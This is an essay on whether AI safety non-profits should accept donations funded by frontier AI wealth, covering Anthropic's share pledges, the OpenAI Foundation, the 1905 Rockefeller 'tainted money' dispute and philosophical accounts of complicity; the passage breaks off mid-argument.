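# Should AI safety organisations accept donations from people who profit from frontier AI?

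## Who is offering the money, and to whom

An AI safety organisation is a non-profit that does research, evaluation, policy work or campaigning meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who founded, work for or invested in these companies have become rich from them, and some of those people worry about the dangers of what the companies are building and want to pay for work to reduce them. Opponents of accepting their donations say that the money is the proceeds of a grave wrong, that taking it lends the giver respectability, or that it will make watchdogs depend on the companies they monitor. Supporters answer that the money will do more good with a safety organisation than anywhere else it is likely to go.

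AI-derived money means donations funded by pay, shares or investment gains from a frontier AI company. The donor can be the company itself, its founders and executives, its ordinary staff, former staff who kept their shares, outside investors, or a foundation whose endowment consists of company stock. These donors differ in how much influence they have over the company's conduct and how much they gain if it does well. For example, a former engineer with a few thousand shares has almost no influence, while a foundation that shares its board with the company has a great deal.

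### Founders and staff at Anthropic

Much of the new money comes from the initial public offering of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share could value the company at around $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis (counting every promised share), according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

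That figure is uncertain. In March, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same promise at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate of the founders' holdings. Its value on paper has roughly tripled since then and could fall as fast. The promise is also a statement of what seven people intend to do with shares, most of which they cannot yet transfer.

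Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic and social movement whose members try to give money where each dollar does the most measurable good. This has led them mainly to global health, animal welfare and AI safety, so charities in those fields expect to hear from Anthropic's employees. However, two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from the movement.

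Ordinary staff receive part of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over time. They can give vested shares directly to a charity or put them in a donor-advised fund, an account held by a sponsoring organisation from which the donor recommends grants later. Anthropic matches these gifts with non-voting Class N shares. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, gives the matching ratio as three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the one-to-one match applies to staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later.

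If an early employee donates 100 shares at the higher matching ratio, the company adds 300, and charity receives 400. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the match as a cost to Anthropic's other owners. An organisation that would accept money from employees but not from the company has to decide how to treat a matched gift, which includes money from both.

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff take part in the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Besides making their donation larger, pledging shares gives employees voting power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the share prospectus, describes a separate Class E share that carries votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. Employees hold these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they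 have pledged to charity.

Staff have pledged far more than they have given. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimates, according to UA.News, that those pledges may be worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion, depending on the share price on the day of transfer and whether employees fulfil their pledges.

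The clearest record of completed gifts is from August 2026, when staff donated vested shares and Anthropic booked a $2 billion expense to match them. Anthropic settled the obligation in October with about 28 million Class N shares, Protos reports. Staff must therefore have given between 9 million shares, if every donor qualified for a three-to-one match, and 28 million, if all were matched one to one. Together, the staff gifts and the match were worth roughly $2.7 billion to $4 billion at the board's valuation of the stock. Charities may have less than this to spend, because shares given to donor-advised funds may stay there until the donor recommends a grant.

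Sale restrictions explain part of the gap. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most must use a preset trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the report on KSL.

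The founders must wait longer to sell all their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, citing the prospectus, reports that they must generally hold their shares for up to a year after the listing, but may transfer up to 29% of them from about the 180th day, in May 2027. Some employees and former employees already have cash from a sale Anthropic opened in February 2026, which let them sell up to $6 billion of shares. Former staff who sold then can give the proceeds to anyone they like.

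### The company's own giving

A month before the listing, Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The initial 5% is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.

For now, the 5% that Anthropic has "committed" is best thought of as a reserve that the company controls and says it will spend on the public. The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company has no duty to give anything away, whereas a private foundation must pay out 5% of its assets every year. He said Anthropic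 could also take the money back. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that the structure also doesn't require the Fund to file the public tax returns that a foundation files, though Anthropic has promised to report on the Fund's activities. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could switch between large gifts to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI.

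Anthropic rules out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the rule does not apply to the company's other giving. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, an advocacy group on AI policy, and described the gift as a way to draw more attention to the policy debate. It gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco around the time of the listing. It also pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places workers with non-profits. According to WOKV, at least 400 host organisations will each receive a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude.

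By Anthropic's count, the Fund, the co-founders' promise and the staff scheme together cover about a fifth of the company's shares. These are shares still in the founders' names, shares that staff have promised, shares held in reserve and a much smaller number that have changed hands.

### Investors and foundations

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting from it personally. The transfer removes one complaint, that the donors get richer as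 the danger grows, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic's success, which is a worry for any recipient that comes to rely on it.

Most of the couple's fortune comes from Facebook, so the money in a Coefficient grant may not come from AI. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, now has a large AI laboratory, which makes it hard to separate AI wealth from older technology wealth here. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is another early investor in Anthropic who funds AI safety work.

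The OpenAI Foundation is a more unusual case because all but one of its board members also sit on OpenAI's board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The foundation is OpenAI's non-profit parent and holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the company's restructuring in October 2025. It is legally a public charity, so the 5% annual payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. It has pledged an initial $25 billion to health and what it calls "technical solutions to AI resilience", but OpenAI would not give the Chronicle a timetable.

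Its grants up to January 2026 were much smaller than those figures. OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024. In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million for more than 200 non-profits in fields such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. Late that year OpenAI also introduced a $2 million programme for research on the harms of AI. One of the December grants gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community-organising network in a coalition formed to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no restrictions on advocacy beyond the ordinary legal ones, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

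### Who stands to receive it

Donors who have named a purpose for their money have mostly chosen causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's main example of a purpose for its Fund is the labour market. The OpenAI Foundation gave its first large round of grants to community groups, and it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience without specifying the split. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026.

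It is harder to tell where the founders' and employees' pledges will go, because no one has published a breakdown by cause. Effective altruist organisations and AI safety research are likely recipients, according to TechCrunch's interviews, but many effective altruist donations fund other causes, such as malaria nets. Most of this money will probably also go to causes other than AI safety. Even a small share would still be a large sum for its recipients. One percent of the co-founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes in twelve years.

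A good part of that share may reach organisations without the donors' names. Newly rich employees have little time to study charities, and several intermediaries offer to do it for them. Coefficient Giving runs funds for particular causes and solicits donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services for AI safety. When an intermediary combines gifts from many donors and chooses the recipients itself, it is a pooled fund, and the recipients may not know whose money they have.

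AI safety organisations do different kinds of work, and the arguments about accepting money apply to them differently. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended or to understand what goes on inside them. Other scientists can check a method or a proof no matter who paid for it, which gives the researcher some protection, but a funder can still influence which problems get studied.

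Evaluators such as METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) test companies' models and safety claims and report what they find. A donor may work for the company that the evaluator is examining. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that large developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, has observed that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews, Transformer reports.

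Policy bodies draft rules and try to persuade governments to adopt them. Their influence depends on their credibility, and legislators may reasonably ask who funds them, because almost any rule on AI will help some companies and hurt others.

Campaigners for a pause, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want companies to stop building more powerful systems. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thinks it reasonable to suspect that these groups will see little of the money from Anthropic's shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests." If a pause group were offered such money, it would find the decision especially hard, because it publicly says that the work that earned the money should stop.

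## What makes a donation tainted

Tainted money is money that a recipient has a moral reason to refuse because of how someone made it or who is giving it. A hospital may have a stronger moral reason to accept a tainted gift, so calling the gift tainted does not settle whether the hospital should take it. If a charity turns down a blameless but unpopular donor only to avoid bad press, its reason is self-interest, and the donation is not tainted under this definition.

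*Tainted Money and Tainted Donors*, by Moody and Pratt, distinguishes problems with how the donor made the money from problems with the donor, though a swindler's gift may have both. They trace the popularity of the phrase "tainted money" to Washington Gladden, an American minister who in 1905 objected to a gift from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller.

### Rockefeller's gift to the missions

In March 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran overseas missions for the Congregational churches, announced that Rockefeller had given it $100,000. Most of the money was for five educational institutions in Japan, Turkey, Bulgaria, India and Ceylon. Rockefeller headed Standard Oil, and many Americans believed he had used its size to squeeze out smaller competitors, fix prices and influence officials.

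Gladden was a pastor in Columbus, Ohio, and the elected moderator of the denomination's National Council. *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?* (Conley, 1969) follows his campaign through his manuscripts and the newspapers. "We do not want this man's money," Gladden told his congregation on 26 March. A few days later he wrote in an article that the money "does not rightfully belong to the man who gives it". He also thought the churches had a duty to denounce Rockefeller and could not decently do so while taking his money. That September he argued before the Board that gifts from such men endangered academic freedom in colleges and free speech in churches.

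Other ministers joined him. A committee from Boston and elsewhere in New England cited "repeated and recent formidable indictments" of Standard Oil, according to *Tainted Money* (1905), a newspaper notice from that March. The Commoner's *A Ringing Protest* (1905) reports their later statement that the church must not stand in a "compromising relation" to Rockefeller.

Amory Bradford defended the gift, writing that Rockefeller had answered an appeal from an enterprise in extreme need, without becoming the Board's partner or asking for its approval. A. E. Dunning, who edited the denomination's magazine, thought a mission board could not be expected to judge every donor's motives and business methods. The Board's officers said that it merely held and distributed money, and that the courts gave trustees no power to return a gift once they had accepted it.

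Bradford's reply revealed that the Board had been asking Rockefeller for the money for about two years, though Gladden had assumed that Rockefeller offered it. The Board had formally accepted the gift in February and spent about half of it before telling the public. Rockefeller's biographer, Allan Nevins, thought this disclosure ended the controversy. Conley reports that Gladden's biographer, Jacob Dorn, found that it strengthened the protesters' case, and that from then on Gladden focused on the Board having asked for the money.

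At the Board's annual meeting in Seattle on 15 September, Gladden moved that its officers should not "invite nor solicit" donations from "persons whose gains have been made by methods morally indefensible or socially injurious". His draft that morning had applied to gains "generally believed" to come from such methods, but he dropped those words in committee. The Board tabled both his motion and a rival one that endorsed its existing principles. *Will Not Refuse Tainted Money* (1905), a front-page report in Portland's Morning Oregonian, wrongly announced in its headline that the Board had voted Gladden down. The Board kept Rockefeller's money, which 164 of the 189 members who wrote in that spring had wanted it to do. Some members later said that they would follow the substance of Gladden's proposal anyway.

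Gladden's resolution does not fit his claim about ownership very well. The resolution would still have let the Board cash an unsolicited cheque from Rockefeller. If the money really belonged to other people, the Board should not have kept it, whether or not it had asked for it. A ban on asking for donations makes more sense as a way to stop the churches from courting a man they ought to criticise.

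Gladden repeated both complaints in Portland two days after the Seattle speech. He preached that wealth from "predatory combinations" came out of the earnings of working people. That evening he said that lawless financiers hoped to win God over with "ostentatious gifts to colleges and charities" (Morning Oregonian's *Gladden Grills the Money-Mad* (1905)).

Writers on the subject usually contrast Gladden with William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army. Booth supposedly said that the trouble with tainted money is "t'aint enough of it". Quartz introduces the line with "reportedly", and Moody and Pratt doubt that he said it. Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) gives a different line, also as alleged, in which Booth promises to wash the money clean "with the grateful tears of widows and orphans". He may have said neither, but Moody and Pratt,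 relying on Winston's 1999 book about the Salvation Army, say that he strongly favoured taking such money and thought that good use washed it clean.

### Four reasons to refuse

Gladden's objections and most later ones rest on four reasons: the money belongs to someone else, the donor earned it by doing wrong, accepting it honours or protects the donor, or the gift gives the donor influence over the recipient. A gift can be open to only one of these objections.

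Suppose a thief puts stolen cash in a charity's collection box and nobody ever learns his name. The charity gives him no honour and he gets no say in its work. Once the charity discovers that the cash is stolen, it still may not keep it, because the cash belongs to the victim. The charity should get the cash to the victim, since returning it to the thief would leave the victim no better off. Spending it on good works would not wash it clean, as Booth claimed, because comforting one widow does not repay another whom the thief robbed.

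That the money belongs to someone else is therefore a very strong reason to refuse a gift, but it applies to few gifts because it requires an identifiable owner. Gladden could say that Rockefeller's fortune was not rightfully his, but the people with a claim on it would have been ruined competitors and millions of customers, each overcharged by a little, and no one could have worked out how much each was owed. When the victims are so many and so scattered, the complaint about ownership becomes a complaint about how the donor earned the money.

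A tobacco heir's gift to a hospital is a purer example of that complaint. The heir owns the fortune, no smoker can demand his money back, and the heir may never have worked for the company. If the hospital has a reason to refuse, it must be that the fortune came from selling a product that killed customers while the company played down the danger.

It is harder to say what the hospital would do wrong by accepting. The deaths have already happened, and refusing the cheque will not undo them. Barsky, a professor of social work, argues for refusal on the grounds that an agency has a duty not to condone or support people who exploit or mistreat others. He grants that an agency which accepts such a gift may intend only to help its clients, but replies that it has other ways to raise funds. That shows at most that the agency could do without the money, not that taking it condones the donor's conduct.

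There are two better grounds. If the wrongdoing is still going on, charities that welcome its profits may make it easier to continue. And the people the donor harmed may have a better claim to the money than anyone else, even if no court would enforce it. Rob Reich, then director of Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, built on this second ground when he told Quartz that charities should refuse money from a corrupt source unless their work addresses the original harm. Under his rule, a lung clinic could take the tobacco heir's gift but an opera house could not. The blood-money objection is about whether money from frontier AI companies is wrongfully earned.

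The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took donations from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with a conviction for a child sex crime, and concealed them. Epstein's critics condemned him for assaulting girls, and how he made his money was hardly the issue. Bruce Sievers, who lectures on philanthropy at Stanford, told Quartz that this was a clear-cut case for refusal. If he is right, a donation can be tainted even when the donor made the money honestly.

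One reason a donation can be tainted is legitimation, the respectability a donor or industry gains when a trusted body accepts its money. A university that thanks a man for supporting science helps him present himself as a benefactor. Epstein's case also involved the safety of people at the university. Rahwan and Leuker, in *When tainted money should fund public goods* (2023), point out that taking such donations can put staff in uncomfortable or dangerous situations.

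The Sackler family's gifts to museums combine legitimation with wrongful earning. The family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin. Critics accuse the company of profiting from America's opioid crisis, and the family denies wrongdoing. Prospect puts the family's gifts to British educational and cultural bodies at around £80 million. The Victoria and Albert Museum had a Sackler Courtyard, and the British Museum and the National Gallery had Sackler Rooms. According to Moody and Pratt, most people who knew the Sackler name before the scandal grew knew it from buildings like these. A museum that removes the name but keeps the money removes much of the legitimation, but doesn't change how the money was earned.

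A donation can be tainted even if the donor has done nothing wrong, because the donor has a stake in what the recipient does or says. An innocent donor who wants a think tank to reach a certain conclusion threatens its honesty as much as a criminal who wants the same. Quartz gives the example of the Koch brothers, owners of an oil company, whose donations gained them considerable influence at universities.

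Using a donation to repair harm and limiting the donor's influence can favour different recipients. Reich thinks the Sacklers should give only to organisations that fight opioid addiction. But these organisations' findings and campaigns could hurt the family most, so the family would gain the most from softening them. Moody and Pratt raise a similar possibility when they ask whether an oil company might be a more tainted donor to an environmental group than to an arts group. An AI safety organisation offered money from AI is in a similar position to the addiction charity. If the money does come from a harm, few recipients are better suited to spend it on repair, but the organisation also has more independence to lose than most.

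### Anonymity, repentance and gifts without conditions

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argued after the Epstein scandal that institutions may take money from criminals, and from people who grew rich corruptly, if the gift is anonymous. He worried that public gifts would make such donors look respectable. He wrote that people who know little about Rockefeller or Andrew Carnegie think nothing bad of them "because whitewashing works".

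Anonymity would prevent that if the donor's name stayed secret. But Lessig himself called Epstein's gift a "ticking time bomb" because it was bound to come out, and Reich replied in Quartz that this undermines the argument, since a donor can always tell friends. Sievers would let a charity take a cheque with no name on it, but not agree to keep a known donor's name secret. Donors can't influence a charity that doesn't know who they are, but a director who does know can still try to please them. Hiding the name from the public makes this worse, because outsiders don't know what to look for. Anonymity also doesn't help theft victims or people harmed by the donor's business.

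Repentance matters more to concerns about how the donor earned the money than to concerns about influence. Prospect distinguishes gifts meant to apologise and make amends from gifts that buy good publicity. A donor who admits the wrong and pays to repair it has answered much of Reich's objection, and an honest public admission also makes it harder to use the gift to hide the wrong. A repentant thief should still repay his victim before giving to charity. Repentance may not weaken a donor's stake in the recipient's conclusions, especially if he has kept his shares.

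Giving without conditions mainly reduces the donor's influence, because the recipient decides how to spend the money. Some influence remains if the recipient hopes for another gift next year. It doesn't change whether the money was the donor's to give or whether it was wrongly earned, and it affects legitimation only if the condition was displaying the donor's name. Reich suggested going further, with a non-profit fund that pools money from "dastardly" people. This would put some distance between donor and recipient, and the fund could direct the money towards repairing the harm. The fund would still have to refuse stolen money, and donors might gain respectability from the fund instead.

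### What fundraisers and the public accept

Rahwan and Leuker tested which features of a donation affect whether people think an institution should accept it. In three preregistered experiments between December 2019 and March 2021, each participant read a short description of a proposed donation, with the details varied at random, and answered on a six-point scale. The researchers then divided the answers into "accept" and "reject". Two of the experiments used members of the American public (2,019 and 2,566 people), and the third used 694 members of the Association of Fundraising Professionals.

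| Donor | Public who would accept | Fundraisers who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of sexual assault, money from another source | 36% | Not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from another source | 52% | Not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from the fraud | 18% | Not asked |
| Convicted of hiding a product's health risks, money from that product | 22% | Not asked |
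| Convicted of investment fraud, source of money unclear | 52% | 37% |
| Head of a controversial company, no recent convictions | 84% | 80% |

The two investment fraud cases that state the source of the money involve the same donor and differ only in that source. Acceptance is 34 percentage points lower when the money comes from the fraud. The donor's character also matters, since only about a third of the public would accept money from a sex offender even when his crimes had nothing to do with how he earned it.

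The controversial donor was the chief executive of a company that some people credit with changing society for the better and others criticise over data privacy, the environment or racism. More than 85% of both the public and fundraisers would accept the gift when the concern was privacy or the environment. When it was racism, 74% of the public and 63% of fundraisers would accept. Rahwan and Leuker ran a further experiment with 600 people to test whether the more favourable description of the executive's company explained the gap in acceptance between criminals and controversial executives, and the gap remained.

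Anonymity made gifts only slightly more acceptable, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and among fundraisers the effect was no longer reliable after the researchers controlled for other factors. If people mainly objected to honouring the donor, anonymity should have made a bigger difference. But some participants may have disliked the secrecy itself, so the result is not strong evidence that they care little about legitimising the donor.

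Fundraisers were warier of large gifts. Across both kinds of donor, 67% would accept $100 and 50% would accept $100,000, while 25% would accept a large gift from a criminal. The public slightly favoured larger gifts, except from criminals. Rahwan and Leuker suspect that fundraisers know more about the damage a scandal can do. If so, their caution is partly self-protection rather than a moral judgment about the money. The public held universities and museums to slightly higher standards than charities, but the researchers found no such difference among fundraisers judging gifts to their own institutions.

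Half of the 52 fundraisers in a separate March 2023 survey had dealt with a tainted donor. Only 18 of the 52, or 35%, worked for an institution with a policy on such donors, and four of those policies prohibited donations from criminals. The sample is so small that the true share with a policy could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

The controversial executive is the study's closest match to a founder of a frontier AI company, and the high acceptance rate suggests that most Americans would not be shocked if a charity took a founder's money. But the match is loose, partly because no recipient in the experiments was responsible for monitoring the donor's company, so the answers offer little evidence about influence. The largest gift was $100,000, which is tiny compared with what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The gifts were also imaginary, and the public samples were young, with an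 average age of 32 or 33.

Even a perfect survey could not settle whether accepting a gift is right. If 90% of the public thought that a charity could keep stolen cash, the cash would still belong to the victim. Public opinion matters more to legitimation, which depends on what people come to think of the donor. But Rahwan and Leuker asked whether the institution should take the money, not whether taking it would improve the donor's reputation. Gladden's morning draft would have made public opinion the test, since it covered gains "generally believed" to be ill-gotten. The version he moved that afternoon would have required the Board to find out how the donor actually made his money.

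## The blood-money objection

The blood-money objection is the claim that AI-derived money is the proceeds of a grave wrong, so that taking it makes the recipient a party to that wrong. Some people doubt that a charity becomes a party to anything by cashing a cheque, but still think that it makes the industry look respectable. An argument for refusal that covers both complaints has five steps:

1. Building frontier AI now is wrong, because it imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
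2. Everyone who profits from building it shares responsibility for the wrong.
3. Their donations are proceeds of the wrong.
4. An organisation that accepts such proceeds becomes complicit in the wrong, or lends the industry legitimacy.
5. AI safety organisations should therefore refuse the money.

The blood-money objection is harder for AI safety organisations to dismiss than it would be for a museum that took a founder's money and thought AI harmless, because most AI safety organisations exist to reduce the risk that the objection assumes.

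### Is building frontier AI wrong?

Some people who work for the companies accept much of the accusation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he took a job helping to design Claude's character even though he gives the technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

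Critics consider building frontier AI worse than making cigarettes. Smoking kills about 8 million people a year. A one-in-ten chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as smoking causes in a century at the present rate. Smokers also choose to buy cigarettes, at least at first, while most of the people AI endangers have no say. Heads of AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, so their staff can hardly plead ignorance.

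That arithmetic leaves out why people do the work. Many AI staff believe that their company helps protect the public from more dangerous AI, but hardly anyone in the tobacco trade can believe that selling cigarettes protects the public from deadlier ones. If the AI staff are wrong, their sincerity makes them less blameworthy but doesn't make anyone safer. The 800 million deaths are also a total for the whole industry, which a new company may increase or reduce.

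Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably reduces the chance of disaster. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models, publish the findings, set an example of careful practice and support regulation with unusual authority. In his view, this outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% without the company and 18% with it. Even if the company's own models accounted for 5 of those 18 points, everyone would be safer because it exists, so it would be odd to call its profits the proceeds of a wrong against them.

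*The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, by Unterreiner, discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros that has the same structure. C is about to do 12 units of damage to A, and B can prevent it only by doing 7 units of damage to A first. B seems to owe A nothing if he acts to spare A the worse injury, but he seems to owe compensation if he acts out of spite, even though A's injury is the same. A founder who builds AI to keep people safer would have the same excuse as the well-meaning B, but one who builds it to get rich would not. However, B stops C, while a careful AI company doesn't stop its rivals. It joins them in developing AI and hopes to influence how they do it.

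Whether that hope is reasonable depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe. Carlsmith says he is less sure than he would like, and notes that anyone imagining the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercial models for Amazon and the military. Every competitor can also claim to be the careful one. The case for calling the work wrong is therefore stronger against some companies than others, and an organisation that relies on that case has to judge each company separately.

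The companies may have wronged people even though the catastrophe has not happened, just as a man who drives home drunk wrongs the other people on the road even if he hits nobody. But in both cases there is no injured victim to compensate, which affects what should happen to the money.

The industry may also have done ordinary harm already. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, accuses AI companies of copying copyrighted and personal material without permission, underpaying data workers in poorer countries and polluting through their hardware. A writer whose books a company copied unlawfully would have a better claim to compensation than any safety organisation. But these alleged harms are much less serious than endangering everyone, and similar accusations would rule out money from many other large businesses.

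### Who shares responsibility

Profit is a poor measure of guilt. A receptionist who joined an AI company early may have made more money than a senior researcher who joined late. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a better measure in their account of complicity, which *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* applies to fertility medicine. On their account, anyone who knowingly and willingly contributes to a wrong is complicit to some degree, whatever their purpose. The degree depends on factors such as how central the contribution is, whether it is reversible, whether the person helped to plan the wrong and how far they share the wrongdoer's aims.

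The objection is strongest against founders by almost every measure. They decided to build the systems, they set the pace of development and they understand the danger. Their main defence is that the company lowers the total risk, and if that is false they have little other defence.

Capabilities researchers have less say over the plan, but they supply the more powerful models that create the danger. They often reply that someone else would do the job if they left. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on services for drug users, uses Gregory Mellema's analysis of complicity to explain why being replaceable doesn't excuse someone. If Red sells Pat a gun and Pat commits murder with it, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. Being easy to replace affects how much difference Red made, but he still supplied the weapon.

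Safety researchers at the companies are harder to judge. Remmelt thinks they do net harm, because their methods help turn models into products, their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire others to build those abilities, and their presence makes the company look responsible. Derek Shiller replied that they can monitor the companies, make colleagues take the danger more seriously and blow the whistle if necessary. Benjamin Hilton of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt. Carlsmith goes further and thinks a safety researcher can be right to work at a company that does harm overall. If so, a donor could have earned her money ethically at a company that deserves blame.

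Support staff meet the minimum for complicity if the work is wrong and they know it, but an engineer who maintains the office network contributes little that is specific to AI. Investors' contributions vary more. Someone who backed a company in its first year gave it money to train models, whereas a person who buys its shares on the stock market years later usually pays another shareholder, so the company receives nothing.

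A rule that treated all these donors alike would therefore be unfair to many of them. If a charity instead based refusals on each donor's guilt, it would have to find out what they did, what they knew and whether they still do it. That is feasible for a founder's gift of $10 million, but investigating a $500 gift from someone in the accounts department would cost more than the gift is worth.

### Are the donations proceeds of the wrong?

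Someone can profit because of a wrong without holding its proceeds. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, imagine that a terrorist's bomb drives Bill into a café, where he meets Susan and the two start a lucrative business. They would be poorer without the bomb, yet they have no special duty to its victims. AI wages and shares are much more closely connected to the alleged wrong, because companies give them in return for building the technology.

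How much of the money is tainted depends on what is wrong with building frontier AI. If nobody should be building it at all, all the profit is tainted. If the wrong is building it too fast and with too few precautions, only the extra profit from doing so is tainted, and nobody can separate that from what customers would have paid a more careful company. Goodin and Barry's *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* leaves open what people should give up when wrongful gains can't be separated from rightful earnings.

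Goodin and Barry propose a rule for people who are unsure whether a wrong took place. In their example, a man finds letters hinting that his late father bribed Harvard to admit him. If his education was worth $100,000 to him and he thinks there is a 30% chance of a bribe, he could give up $30,000. By the same rule, a founder who thought it 30% likely that building frontier AI was wrong would give away 30% of the gains. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80%. But Goodin and Barry wrote the rule for innocent people who learn later that they may have benefited from a wrong, and a founder chose the work. According to Unterreiner's summary, Avia Pasternak holds that people who choose to benefit from a wrong can owe its victims more than they gained.

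If the donations are proceeds of a wrong, these principles require the donor to part with them, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants charities to refuse them. Goodin and Barry think the duty to give up the gains holds even when nobody can identify the victim. Where the gains from bribery exceed what the victims are owed, they suggest the surplus might go towards preventing bribery in the admissions office. Funding AI safety organisations is the nearest equivalent here. The people wronged are everyone the technology endangers, and they can't all be compensated directly, but work that makes the technology safer benefits all of them. Funding that work may be part of what someone who profited from the danger owes. It can't be all they owe while they continue to build the technology, because paying for past danger doesn't give anyone permission to create more.

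### What accepting a gift contributes

A charity could be involved in the donor's wrong by contributing to it, encouraging it or benefiting from it afterwards. Lepora and Goodin, in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), reserve "complicity" for a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They suggest that a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past may not be complicit, since the pardon cannot have helped to bring it about. Frontier AI is still being built, so a charity cannot rely on this point, but it does suggest looking for ways in which taking the money helps that work continue.

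A gift to a safety organisation supplies the AI company with no chips, engineers or capital, but it may help the company recruit. Anthropic's promise to match its employees' gifts is worth more to an idealistic applicant if the charities she cares about will accept the shares. The offer would be weaker if they all refused, but a refusal by just one would make little difference, because she could choose another.

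Encouragement is more plausible, because a donation can ease the donor's conscience. An engineer who doubts that she should be building AI may stay another year because her pay supports safety research. In Mellema's terms, the charity would then facilitate the harm by making it more likely. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving Now* describes this as moral self-licensing, in which a good deed leaves the donor feeling free to do harm, and recommends that non-profits screen donors for it. It also counts people who visit a museum or attend a university that took such a gift as complicit in the donor's later harms. By Lepora and Goodin's test that goes too far, since a visitor who has never heard of the donor does not know of any contribution to those harms and is not to blame for not knowing. A director who encourages an engineer to stay in her job and keep giving bears much more responsibility.

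Accepting a gift could also amount to condoning the donor's work. Mellema counts condoning as a form of complicity. Lepora and Goodin do so only if it affects what the wrongdoer does, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their categories, lists people who condone wrongs or consort with wrongdoers as "shady non-contributors". A charity can avoid the charge under either definition by continuing to challenge the donor's company in public, as PICO California said it would after taking the OpenAI Foundation's grant. If a charity stops criticising the company after taking the money, it is much harder to believe that it doesn't condone the work.

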